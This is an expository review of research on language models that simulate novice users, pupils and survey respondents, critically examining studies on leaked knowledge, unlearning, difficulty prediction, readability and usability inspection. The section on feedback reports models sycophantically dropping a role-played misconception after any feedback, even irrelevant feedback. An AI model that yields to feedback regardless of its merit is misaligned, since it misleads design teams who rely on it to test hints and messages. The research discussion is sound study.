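The differences that a writer wants to detect can also be small. In a test with 4,563 people and 31 texts on subjects including law and finance, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) found that simplifying the texts raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. Single-pass reading missed the Norwegian pupils' average by 3 to 13 points. An error of that size would cancel out in a comparison only if it were the same for the original and the simplified text. In the Norwegian study, the error varied with the type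 of question. With Llama 3.3, the gap was 2 points on questions that asked pupils to locate information and 17 on those that asked them to interpret or reflect.

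## Simulated learners and methods for building in ignorance

Design teams rarely have a written account of what a new user knows, so it is hard to tell when a simulated user shows knowledge a new user would lack. Education researchers often do. They build simulated pupils so that teachers can practise and developers can test tutoring programs, and they give each pupil a profile of what it has mastered and what it misunderstands. They can then count the replies that contradict the profile. They have also tried to simulate ignorance by changing the model itself or limiting what it sees.

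### A pupil who cannot borrow

Raphael is a simulated third-grader. To work out 325 − 74, he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 351 instead of 251. According to his profile, he understands place value and knows subtraction facts up to 20 by heart, but he doesn't understand borrowing. If a teacher explains borrowing, he is supposed to go back to his own method on the next problem.

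*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied Raphael and two other simulated pupils, a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and a fifth-grader who identifies an unknown powder. It analysed 130 conversations that teachers and trainee teachers had held with the pupils, containing 3,339 pupil replies. Human annotators had marked the replies that broke the pupils' profiles.

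| | Adding | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's replies | 958 | 1,768 | 613 |
| Violations of the profile | 181 | 251 | 56 |
| Share that leaked knowledge | 36.5% | 66.9% | 55.4% |
| Share that leaked awareness | 7.7% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

Knowledge leaks when the pupil does something he shouldn't be able to do. One teacher asked Raphael how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. He correctly answered 295, but his method of always taking the smaller digit from the larger gives 315. Awareness leaks when the pupil recognises his own error, for instance by explaining why his method is wrong, or when he learns something the profile says he won't. The same distinction matters in a usability test. A simulated newcomer might tap the wrong icon, as a novice would, but then remark that she has probably misread it. A real user with a false belief would carry on.

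Simulated pupils can also know too little. When a teacher asked Raphael to take 70 from 120, he said he didn't know, although his faulty method gives 150. Across the three tasks, up to 65 percent of the violations showed too much competence, through leaked knowledge or leaked awareness. In the adding task, the share was at most 44 percent. Knowledge leaked about five times as often as awareness, but Xu and colleagues did not control how often teachers asked about each, so this doesn't show which is harder to suppress.

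The violations make up 15 percent of all replies, but this is not a general failure rate for simulated pupils, because Xu and colleagues chose only conversations with at least one violation. If any conversations had none, the rate across all conversations must be lower.

### From a single question to a conversation

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the same failures would happen again. They took cases of too much competence from the subtraction and science tasks, both of which had run on GPT-5.3-chat, and gave the teacher's last question to five model set-ups, three times each. They varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. These are the shares of GPT-5.3-chat's new replies that broke the profile:

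| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The old conversation, within its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The old conversation, turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation with the same teacher questions | 70.0% | 33.3% |

In the last row, the model gave its own replies from the start, and another model adjusted the teacher's questions where they no longer made sense.

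The rise from 61.7 to 90 percent probably overstates the effect of conversation. Xu and colleagues selected these conversations because they had ended in a failure, so replaying one also repeats whatever caused the failure. A new conversation removes much of that, and the rate for subtraction falls to 70 percent. The percentages suggest about 20 subtraction cases with three runs each, which would make the difference between 61.7 and 70 percent only five replies out of 60. Still, the single question produced the lowest rate in four of the five model set-ups, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent.

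The labels add some uncertainty. Four language models judged each reply, and people who checked about 200 replies on which at least three models had agreed accepted 81 percent of the verdicts. Even so, a simulated newcomer that seems ignorant when a team quizzes it with separate questions before a session may show more knowledge during the session.

### Feedback that should not help

A pupil who holds a real misconception should give it up when someone addresses it, and usually not when someone says something irrelevant. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into a test. Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/4 by adding the tops and the bottoms separately, which gives 2/6. The teacher may explain that he needs a common denominator, talk about multiplication instead, or just say that the answer is wrong. Do and colleagues measured how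 often the simulated pupil switched to the correct answer after each kind of feedback, and combined the three rates into a score:

score = rate after relevant feedback − ½ × (rate after irrelevant feedback + rate after "that's wrong")

A pupil scores 1 for changing his answer only after relevant feedback and 0 for always changing it. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters switched to the correct answer 73, 68 and 59 percent of the time and scored about 0.1. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, switched 96, 94 and 93 percent of the time and scored about 0.02. None of the seven models scored above 0.14, even when instructed to consider whether the feedback was relevant.

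The models usually worked out the correct answer and explained it in terms of the feedback, rather than simply conceding, so the transcript reads as if a pupil has learned something. This would mislead a team that used simulated newcomers to test a hint or an error message, because a useless message would appear to work.

Do and colleagues compared the models with an ideal pupil rather than real ones. Some real pupils would find their mistake after hearing only that the answer was wrong, so a realistic score is probably below 1. The models also received the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to guess it. That can't fully explain the results, because when Do and colleagues had the models explain the wrong answer first, several of the stronger ones described the misconception correctly and still dropped it after any feedback.

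One remedy is to store the simulated student's beliefs outside the conversation. *AdaTutor* (2026), a tutoring system tested on simulated students, does this with two calls to a language model. After each piece of feedback, the first call updates a record of what the student knows, and the second writes the student's reply without changing the record. This keeps the student's beliefs fixed during the reply, but the first call could still mark something as learned too soon.

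Training helped more than instructions did. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write examples of pupils who changed their answers only after relevant feedback, then used these examples to train two small models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.56 higher on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 higher on a set of real multiple-choice questions after training. Because the examples taught exactly the behaviour that earns a high score on the test, the gains show that a model can learn to hold on to an error, but not that it does so in the way a child would.

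### Removing knowledge from the model

The most direct answer to the competence paradox, the argument that a capable model can't set aside what it knows, is to remove that knowledge. In machine unlearning, developers train a model further so that it loses particular knowledge while keeping the rest.

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tested unlearning on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming. They chose 16 common concepts and trained the model to give plausible wrong answers to up to half of the questions about them, while also training it to keep its performance on a separate set of questions. They then tested it on unused questions about the 16 concepts. The original model got about 85 percent right. Accuracy fell to around 75 percent when 10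 percent of the questions were used for unlearning, and below 50 percent when 40 percent were used.

Retraining the model on the original answers restored part of the lost accuracy. So did having a more knowledgeable model correct its mistakes and training it on the explanations. A simulated newcomer also needs to be able to learn, since real newcomers learn an app as they use it.

Song and colleagues describe the results as more novice-like than those of models that only receive a prompt. But they compare the altered model's accuracy only with the original model's, and leave the comparison with prompted novices to future work. They also tested no human beginners, so a score below 50 percent shows that the model has become worse at Python, but not that it struggles with the same questions as beginners do.

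The method may also produce false beliefs rather than the lack of knowledge of a newcomer who has no idea what a compass icon means. In one published example, the altered model confidently explained that a Python command for linking two errors hides one of them from attackers. This is what one would expect after training towards wrong answers.

Changes to a model can also spread further than intended. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small models on single algebra mistakes, such as expanding 3(2x + 4) to 6x + 4. The models began to make the mistake in problems where it didn't belong. Mixing in correct examples, as few as 25 percent of the total, prevented this. The models learned a misconception reliably only when the examples showed each step of the faulty working, not just the wrong final answer. Records of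 taps on a screen are similar to final answers, because they usually show what a user did but not the reasoning behind it.

If a product didn't exist when a model's training ended, the model has no specific knowledge of it to remove. A team would instead have to remove general knowledge, such as what a compass icon usually stands for, without damaging the model's knowledge of other icons. The team would also have to know which conventions its users don't know. The Python experiment doesn't help identify these, because Song and colleagues chose the concepts by how many questions they had about each, not by what beginners find hard.

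### Controlling the learner from outside

Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *BEAGLE*, left the model unchanged and built a program around it that decides what the simulated student may know, see and do. The students write short Python programs, for example to simulate a bouncing ball. The program works roughly as follows:

1. It picks the student's current activity, such as planning, trying things out or checking, and how long it lasts. The probabilities come from recordings of nine real student sessions.
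2. It tracks which of 24 skills the student has mastered, and can block a skill completely until a tutor gives a hint about it.
3. One call to the model sets a goal and a next step. A separate call writes the code for that step and has no instruction to find out whether the plan is sound.
4. While the student is trying things out, the program hides the details of error messages.

With the mathematics library blocked, for instance, a simulated student calculated the sine of an angle by dividing the angle by 90, which gives 0.33 for 30 degrees instead of the correct 0.5.

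The main measure is error recurrence, the share of error types in a session that occur more than once. It was 7.8 percent for a plain model and 86.2 percent for BEAGLE. Wang and colleagues argue that real novices repeat their errors, but they give no recurrence rate for real students. They place BEAGLE in a realistic range because its rate falls between the plain model's and the 92 percent of an older rule-based simulator, whose errors they consider mechanical. A rate of 50 percent would also fall between the two, so this comparison doesn't establish that 86 percent is more realistic.

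The comparison also favours BEAGLE because its sessions were longer. The plain model solved the main task every time, in about six steps, while BEAGLE solved it in 10 percent of runs and usually used all 30 steps. A longer session offers more chances to repeat an error, and a session with no errors counts as zero recurrence. The error types are also broad, so two unrelated mistakes can count as a repetition. Still, some of the difference is due to BEAGLE's design. When a single call both planned and wrote the code, recurrence fell to 65.3 percent although the sessions were nearly as long, probably because the model silently corrected its own plans.

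Wang and colleagues compared how simulated and real students divided their time between writing code, fixing it and assessing it. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Against 23 real sessions, BEAGLE scored 0.31, compared with 3.82 for the plain model and 0.53 for the best of the other methods. Without the timing taken from real students, BEAGLE's score rose to 6.81, worse than the plain model's. Removing the tracking of skills slightly improved the match, to 0.26. The realistic mix of activities therefore comes from the recordings of real students, not from the simulated ignorance.

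In another test, 71 people watched replays of real and simulated sessions and told them apart 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. This suggests the simulated sessions looked real to people, but Mazor and colleagues' judges couldn't spot pretended ignorance either, even where a simple classifier could.

BEAGLE is closer than unlearning to being usable on a new product. The timing from the nine sessions also improved the match on a mathematical task unlike the ones in those recordings, though that task required many of the same coding skills. To adapt the system to an app, a team would need a list of the knowledge each step requires and a way to detect when a user has applied it. The team could then block knowledge of what the compass means, but only if it had thought to list it, and the designer in the opening example hadn't thought of the compass.

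### Training on real learners' records

Researchers can also train a model on what real learners did instead of giving it a profile. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 real online conversations between tutors and middle-school students working on maths problems, and had models predict the student's next message. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error 2.2 percent of the time. Small Llama models trained on the conversations did so 5 to 8 percent of the time, which still leaves much room for improvement. The trained models also came much closer to the students' style, though their messages were too short. One averaged 2.3 words per message, compared with 4.1 for real students and 10.9 for a prompted model that saw an example conversation.

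Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built a separate simulator for each of 60 real people. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the pooled records of 100 or 200 learners in one subject. For each person, they then trained a copy on that person's earlier records and tested it on the later ones.

| | Records per person | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: StudentSim | Guidance: GPT-5.4 | Guidance: StudentSim |
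|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 73 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 153 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Fidelity here means choosing the same chess move or maths answer as the person, or making a similar mix of errors in an essay. The simulations were compared with real learners, which makes this the strongest test of the three methods. The advantage is large in chess, where Yang and colleagues had by far the most data. It is much smaller elsewhere, amounting to about 26 of the 990 test answers in maths.

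The guidance score is less informative because it measures how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after a tutor's explanation, regardless of what the real student did next. A simulator that abandons its mistakes after any feedback, like the models that Do and colleagues tested, would score well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with real students could show how closely the score tracks students' reactions.

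Yang and colleagues also used the chess simulator to train an AI tutor. Chess players judged 90.5 percent of its explanations free of seriously misleading errors, compared with 71.6 percent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. These ratings didn't measure whether anyone learned. Only the first tutor's training also included a check for misdescribed boards, so the simulated student may not explain the difference. A team that revises a design until simulated users succeed would also have trouble knowing what had improved it.

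StudentSim can't simulate the first users of a new product because it needs records of people using the product, and none exist yet. A company might pool records from newcomers to its earlier apps, which would capture common habits. But tailoring each simulator to one person would still require dozens of records from that person, who would no longer be a newcomer after producing them.

### Stronger models and more reasoning

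These studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models simulate novices better. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally departed from the pupils' profiles less often. But Do and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were less able to maintain a misconception, and Balog and Bakken found that more capable models resembled Norwegian fifth-graders less closely.

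A possible explanation is that the models had different tasks. Raphael's profile spells out the wrong procedure, so a model mainly has to follow it without deviating, and capable models tend to be good at following instructions. "Act like a fifth-grader" leaves the model to work out what the child would get wrong, and a capable model may solve the problem correctly instead. The same applies when the model receives a wrong answer without the misconception behind it. Scarlatos and colleagues' results offer some support for this explanation. When GPT-4.1 received a summary of how the real student had behaved in that conversation, including the errors, its rate of matching those errors rose from 2.2 to 18.7 percent, though it still missed most of them.

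None of these studies tested the explanation directly, and they used different models and measures. A simple check would be to repeat Do and colleagues' experiment with the misconception written into the prompt. If the explanation is right, the stronger models should then become more selective than the weaker ones.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Xu and colleagues found that running GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort instead of none slightly reduced violations on single questions but slightly increased them in conversations. Do and colleagues compared two versions of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of which reasons at length before it answers, and both scored about 0.01. Both versions corrected more than 90 percent of their answers regardless of the feedback, which left little room for a difference.

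Some capable models also fail to admit ignorance, a simpler part of playing a novice. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, needed simulated non-experts who could answer questions about a website they wanted built, including with "don't know" or "don't care". They report that neither a Claude model nor GPT-5 could play a non-expert who gave those answers. They used DeepSeek-R1 instead, which agreed with human annotators 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent agreement among the annotators themselves. Those figures cover all the answers, so they don't show whether DeepSeek-R1 said "don't know" in the right places. Zhou and colleagues give no counts for the models they rejected, and newer models may behave differently.

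If explicit profiles do work best with capable models, that helps a teacher-training programme more than a design team. Teachers have known for decades how children get subtraction wrong, but a team with a new product runs a test because it doesn't know what newcomers will misunderstand. If the team tells the model that the newcomer mistakes the compass for a map, the simulated newcomer will probably avoid the compass, and the team will learn only what it wrote down. The profile becomes more useful after a few real users have revealed the misunderstanding, because the team can then give it to a simulated user and look for problems on screens the real users never reached.

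## Asking a model to predict difficulty instead of playing the novice

A design team that doesn't know what newcomers will misunderstand can ask a model to predict it. The team asks "Which of these screens will confuse a newcomer?" instead of "What would you tap next?", so the model doesn't have to pretend to lack knowledge. It can identify the compass as the icon for all lessons and still predict that many people will mistake it for a map.

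The curse of knowledge can still bias the forecast, as it did for Camerer's informed students, who weren't role-playing either. A model that interprets a screen easily may underestimate how many people will find it hard. But the first-click study by Kuric and colleagues gives some reason to prefer forecasting, because GPT-4.1 came closer to the real clicks when it estimated the clicks of a whole sample than when it played one person at a time.

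### Rating confusion during a walkthrough

In the second study of their walkthrough paper, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walk through the same two apps again, three times each. In the first study, the models had found far fewer failure points than people, although the prompt asked them to mention anything confusing. This time they also had to rate every screen as not at all, slightly or very confusing, and give a reason. GPT-4 rated only about two of 70 screens as very confusing, so the researchers merged "slightly" and "very" into a single "confusing" rating. They checked whether the models had flagged the screens where people had expressed confusion.

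In another condition, the models skipped the walkthrough and rated, one at a time, the screens that people had visited. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means that the model's flags are unrelated to people's confusion.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rating screens during the walkthrough | 5.45 to 7.50 | 2.22 to 5.48 |
| Rating isolated screens | 1.65 to 1.97 | 1.30 to 2.19 |

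All six walkthrough runs predicted people's confusion to a statistically significant degree, but only two of the six runs with isolated screens did.

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. The odds ratio here divides the odds that a flagged screen confused people by the odds that an unflagged screen did. Suppose that 20 of an app's 100 screens confuse people, and two models rate them all:

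| | Confused people | Didn't confuse people |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Model A: not flagged | 10 | 70 |
| Model B: flagged | 18 | 45 |
| Model B: not flagged | 2 | 35 |

Model A's odds ratio is (10/10) / (10/70) = 7, and Model B's is (18/45) / (2/35) = 7. But Model A raises 10 false alarms and misses half the confusing screens, while Model B raises 45 false alarms and misses only two. A designer would use the two lists very differently, but she couldn't tell from the odds ratio which one she has. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many false alarms their models raised.

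They also say the ratios show that people were up to 7.5 times more likely to see a failure point where GPT-4 had flagged one. That overstates the result, because the ratios compare odds, not probabilities. In the example, half of the screens that Model A flagged confused people, compared with one in eight of the others, so a flagged screen was four times as likely to confuse people, although the odds ratio is seven.

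The models did worse on isolated screens partly because a single screen didn't show which step of the task it belonged to. One task was to find an outdoor day trip in Amsterdam and save it. Given only the screen for choosing a city, a model flagged the lack of any reference to outdoor trips or saving. During the walkthrough, the model identified choosing the city as the first step and didn't flag the screen. Repeated runs of the same model also agreed more during the walkthrough. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 in the walkthrough and from −0.09 to 0.62 with isolated screens.

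These results are fairly good evidence that a model can identify difficulties that it doesn't run into itself. They may not hold for an ordinary app, because Zhong and colleagues built the tasks around likely trouble spots and only five people used each app. The model also rates only the screens it visits, and because it stays close to the correct path, it may never reach the page where a lost newcomer ends up.

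### Forecasting how hard a task will feel

Some tasks are tiring or frustrating even for people who complete them. Researchers often measure this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could forecast these ratings. They gave each of 162 people one of three tasks: writing an email from an attached document, buying items on a mock website or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a basic version, a more complex version and a version with poorer presentation.

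Gemini 3.1 Pro then forecast the ratings under four prompts, which combined two choices: whether it worked as an AI or as an imagined person, and whether it only read the materials or carried out the task first. Imagining a person and carrying out the task gave the closest match to the ratings in all three tasks, with the highest correlation, 0.834, for the chatbot.

That correlation says less about comparing designs than it seems to. Kuo and colleagues calculated it from 54 pairs of average ratings, which mix all six scales. Work at a computer presumably involves much more mental than physical demand. A forecast that got only this right would already correlate well with people's ratings, even if it couldn't tell a good website from a bad one. The totals of the six scales give a better idea of whether it can:

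| | Basic version | More complex task | Poorer presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website: people | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Website: model | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Email: people | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email: model | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Chatbot: people | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot: model | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The model correctly predicted that both altered versions of every task would be harder than the basic one. But under all four prompts, it reversed people's ranking of the two altered versions on the website and in the email task. The website result is more convincing, because the difference between people's ratings in the email task was small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 also reversed the ranking in the email task, the only task Kuo and colleagues gave them.

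The poorly presented website showed an item's name only when the user moved the pointer over it, and labelled sizes with numbers that a separate guide explained. People found this version the most demanding. The model's explanations mentioned the size guide but not the hidden names, which probably contributed to its low forecast. On the more complex website, the model reported getting stuck at a disabled sign-up button because it had missed the requirement to verify an address first. Its high forecast may partly reflect its own trouble with the page.

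Kuo and colleagues conclude that a model may be able to compare a design with an altered version of it, but may not reliably compare two different alterations. This limitation would rule out a common use, since teams often want to know which of two candidate designs is easier.

The human ratings may also understate how hard the tasks are for novices. Kuo and colleagues excluded 26 submissions that failed their criteria for genuine effort, for example because the participant bought the wrong items on more than one of the three websites or answered more than a third of the mystery questions wrongly. Some of these people probably rushed, but a test with novices is meant to find users who buy the wrong item because its name is hidden. Requiring participants to have at least 200 approved submissions on the recruitment site may have had a similar effect.

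### Predicting which questions people get wrong

Researchers have tested models' predictions of difficulty most thoroughly on exam questions, because examiners record how many people answer each one correctly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from four sources, and compared the ratings with real test takers' results using rank correlation.

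| | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Hard questions that nearly all models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 32.2% |

GPT-4.1 did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a model with a correlation of 0.44 would pick the harder of two random questions about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The models' ratings also agreed with each other more than with the students' results, so agreement among several models is only weak evidence that they are right.

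The ratings clustered towards the easy end, as we would expect from the curse of knowledge. The models had also seen the correct answer to each question before rating it, much as Camerer's informed students had seen the earnings. Li, Chen and colleagues provided the answers to separate judging a question from solving it. They didn't compare ratings made with and without the answer, so the results don't show how much of the bias came from seeing it.

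The last column of the table suggests another cause. It gives the share of the hardest third of questions, based on students' results, that over 90 percent of the models answered correctly. Tullis and Feder found that people lose a useful cue about a question's difficulty once they no longer struggle with it. A model that answers nearly everything correctly has few mistakes to go by, and these models' ratings barely reflected the mistakes they did make. On average, a model rated a question it had answered wrongly as harder than one it had answered correctly only 56 percent of the time.

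Telling the models to answer as weak, average or strong students typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the medical exam, GPT-4o scored 95.2 percent with no assigned role and 96.0 percent as a weak student. Averaging a model's difficulty ratings across the student prompts did help, raising GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out rather than to the model understanding weaker students.

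### Comparing pairs and simulating classrooms

Models tend to judge difficulty better when they compare two questions than when they put a number on one. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), six openly available models repeatedly chose the harder of two questions from one of two medical licensing exams. Xiong and colleagues turned the choices into a single scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each question a difficulty score so that

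P(A is harder than B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the scores of questions A and B. If A scores one point higher than B, a model should choose it about 73 percent of the time. The scores that best fit all the choices then rank every question, even though most pairs never met.

These comparisons predicted difficulty better than direct ratings from the same models. Xiong and colleagues combined them with other information, including the models' own answers to the questions, and reached correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 on the two exams. The models' own answers added little, and the combined method needed several hundred questions of known difficulty to learn from. Claude Opus 5 did about as well by simply rating each question, at 0.443 and 0.488. GPT-5 reached 0.36 in the earlier study on a larger set of questions that included those of the first exam, so newer models may be getting better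 at predicting difficulty.

A design team could use the same approach by asking a model which of two screens a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand. But it may not work as well for screens, since the model in Synthetic TLX ranked two versions of a website in the wrong order.

In one study of school mathematics, having models role-play pupils predicted question difficulty better than asking them to estimate it directly. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Models were poor at directly estimating what share of pupils would answer a question correctly. The researchers then had the models answer as a class of pupils with different names and four skill levels, with 25 percent of pupils at the lowest level and 15 percent at the highest. The share of simulated pupils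 who answered correctly correlated with the real share at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades.

This result is much better than that of Balog and Bakken's simulated readers, and it seems to contradict the failure of the student prompts. One possible reason is that Acquaye and colleagues used small and medium-sized models, which answered between 56 and 93 percent of the questions correctly on their own, so their errors could help show which questions are hard. A prompt can also leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged while causing a few more errors on the hardest questions, which is enough to improve a ranking.

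Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models weaker at maths predict difficulty better, but their results only partly support this. Gemma-2-9B answered 72 percent of the questions correctly and reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74. Llama-3-8B answered 81 percent correctly but reached only 0.42 to 0.44, while Qwen3-4B answered 93 percent correctly and reached 0.58 to 0.62. The model family seems to matter at least as much as mathematical ability. A team would have trouble choosing a model for a new product without results from real users to check its predictions against.

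### Judging how easy a text is to read

Writers can also ask a model to predict how hard a text will be to read, and a model can easily do this better than the usual alternative, a readability formula such as Flesch-Kincaid. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas and five language models with people's readability ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.37 for the best formula and 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid.

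The formulas don't measure whether a text explains its terms. Flesch-Kincaid gave a children's article about wind power a college-graduate reading level, probably because of long words such as "electricity". It gave a medical abstract full of unexplained abbreviations a tenth-grade level, because abbreviations are short. Llama rated the children's article 4 out of 5 for ease and the abstract 1.

The 0.56 may be slightly too high, because Cachola and colleagues tried three prompts on the same summaries and reported the best result. More importantly, people rated how easy the summaries were to read but didn't answer questions about them. Readers can find a text easy and still misunderstand it, so a model that predicts their ratings perfectly could miss the passages they misunderstand.

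*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) compares models' predictions with the school grades, ages or language levels that publishers and teachers had assigned to texts. For models trained to reason before answering, doing so improved the predictions, raising the rank correlation by 0.14 on average. More reasoning hadn't reliably helped models play pupils with misconceptions. The difference may arise because a model predicting difficulty can use whatever its reasoning brings up.

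One labelled example text per level also helped, and further examples added little to the ranking. The best set-up was a small Qwen model with reasoning and one example per level. It beat every formula on one collection of English texts and on Slovenian schoolbooks, where it scored 0.75 against 0.44 for the best formula. On two other English collections, it did worse than average sentence length alone. Editors had made both by rewriting articles at several levels, and shortening sentences is one of the main ways to do that. A writer who compares a leaflet with its simplified version faces much the same problem, since shorter sentences will improve the score whether or not readers understand more.

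These levels don't measure readers' effort either. Thieffry and Martinc cite eye-tracking research in which formulas, commercial tools and language models all poorly predicted how much effort people spent reading.

### Inspecting the design as an expert

A model can also do a heuristic evaluation, which checks an interface against design principles, such as using the same word for the same thing throughout, without predicting what any particular user will do. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared GPT-4 with ten experienced designers, using screenshots of a rental app and a language-learning app. Five designers evaluated each app. GPT-4 found 73 percent of the usability problems in the rental app and 77 percent in the language app. The five designers combined found 57 and 63 percent, and one designer alone found about 18 percent.

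These percentages depend on how Zhong and colleagues defined the full set of problems. They pooled everything that GPT-4, the designers and five trained research assistants had reported, then judged which reports described real problems, so GPT-4's own findings helped set the total used to score it. No users took part, so the total leaves out any problem that only a confused user would have revealed. The rental app had 133 problems, of which GPT-4 found 97. If tests with users had revealed, say, 67 more, GPT-4's share would have been 49 percent and the designers' 38 percent, and both would have missed more than half of the problems.

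GPT-4 also reported many more things that weren't problems.

| | GPT-4 | Five designers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rental app: real problems | 97 | 76 |
| Rental app: non-problems | 43 | 6 |
| Language app: real problems | 87 | 71 |
| Language app: non-problems | 52 | 3 |

About a third of GPT-4's reports were false alarms, compared with fewer than one in ten of the designers'. One false alarm was that the phone's own Wi-Fi icon could confuse users of the rental app. The prompt probably encouraged false alarms by requiring at least two problems for each of ten principles on every task. The sample instructions for the designers set no minimum. Asking for more reports tends to produce both more real problems and more false alarms, so part of GPT-4's lead may come from the prompt.

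GPT-4 was better than the designers at spotting small layout faults, and unlike theirs, its performance didn't decline during the evaluation. It was worse at noticing problems that involve several screens, finding six of 13 while the designers found 11. For example, it missed that the language app used "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" on different screens. A newcomer looking for a lesson on ordering food could easily get confused by these terms.

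Other work on GPT-4o supports using such inspections only if a person checks them. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), 24.3 percent of the problems GPT-4o reported were false positives, and human experts were better at judging whether users have enough flexibility and control. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (Platt and Luchs, 2025), GPT-4o evaluated 30 websites three times each. It was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less so about how serious it was. A team with 140 reports about one app needs those severity ratings to decide what to fix first.

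## Survey answers and samples of simulated people

An expert inspection may show that newcomers could mistake the compass for a map, but not how many will or whether older newcomers are more likely to. To find out, researchers normally test or survey a sample of people. A company can use a language model to simulate a sample of any size in an afternoon, but a larger simulated sample may not give a more accurate answer, as a larger human sample usually does.

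### The first simulated samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) turned the profiles of real participants in three US election surveys into short first-person descriptions, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican". GPT-3, an early language model, then completed a sentence about how each person had voted. The paper calls these simulated respondents a "silicon sample". GPT-3's answers matched the real person's vote 85 to 89 percent of the time, and its estimates of the Republican vote share were off by 1 to 6 percentage points.

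The descriptions included the person's party and ideology, which makes most votes easy to guess. GPT-3's predictions matched the votes of strong partisans 97 percent of the time. For independents, from whom pollsters have the most to learn, the predictions matched only 53 to 62 percent of the time, and random guessing would match about half.

Other early studies found answers that were too accurate or too uniform. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models answer obscure factual questions as people identified only by a title and surname. With several newer models, including GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer, such as 660°C for the melting point of aluminium. Older models didn't, and Aher and colleagues suspect that training models to be truthful caused the change. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models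 Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models with people on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. One model trained on human feedback expressed over 99 percent approval of President Biden. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), Bisbee and colleagues showed in 2024 that simulated answers can misrepresent how much a population and its subgroups vary.

### Groups that differ too much

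Chen and colleagues tested four models on 10 questions from a US survey of social attitudes and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and the model had to predict that person's answer. They used about 100 respondents per question. For comparison, they built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among other real people with the same characteristics.

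These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it gave a single answer per person:

| | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Correct answers: model | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Typical gap between groups, relative to the real gap | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Comparisons in which the model picked the wrong group as highest | 50% | 72% |

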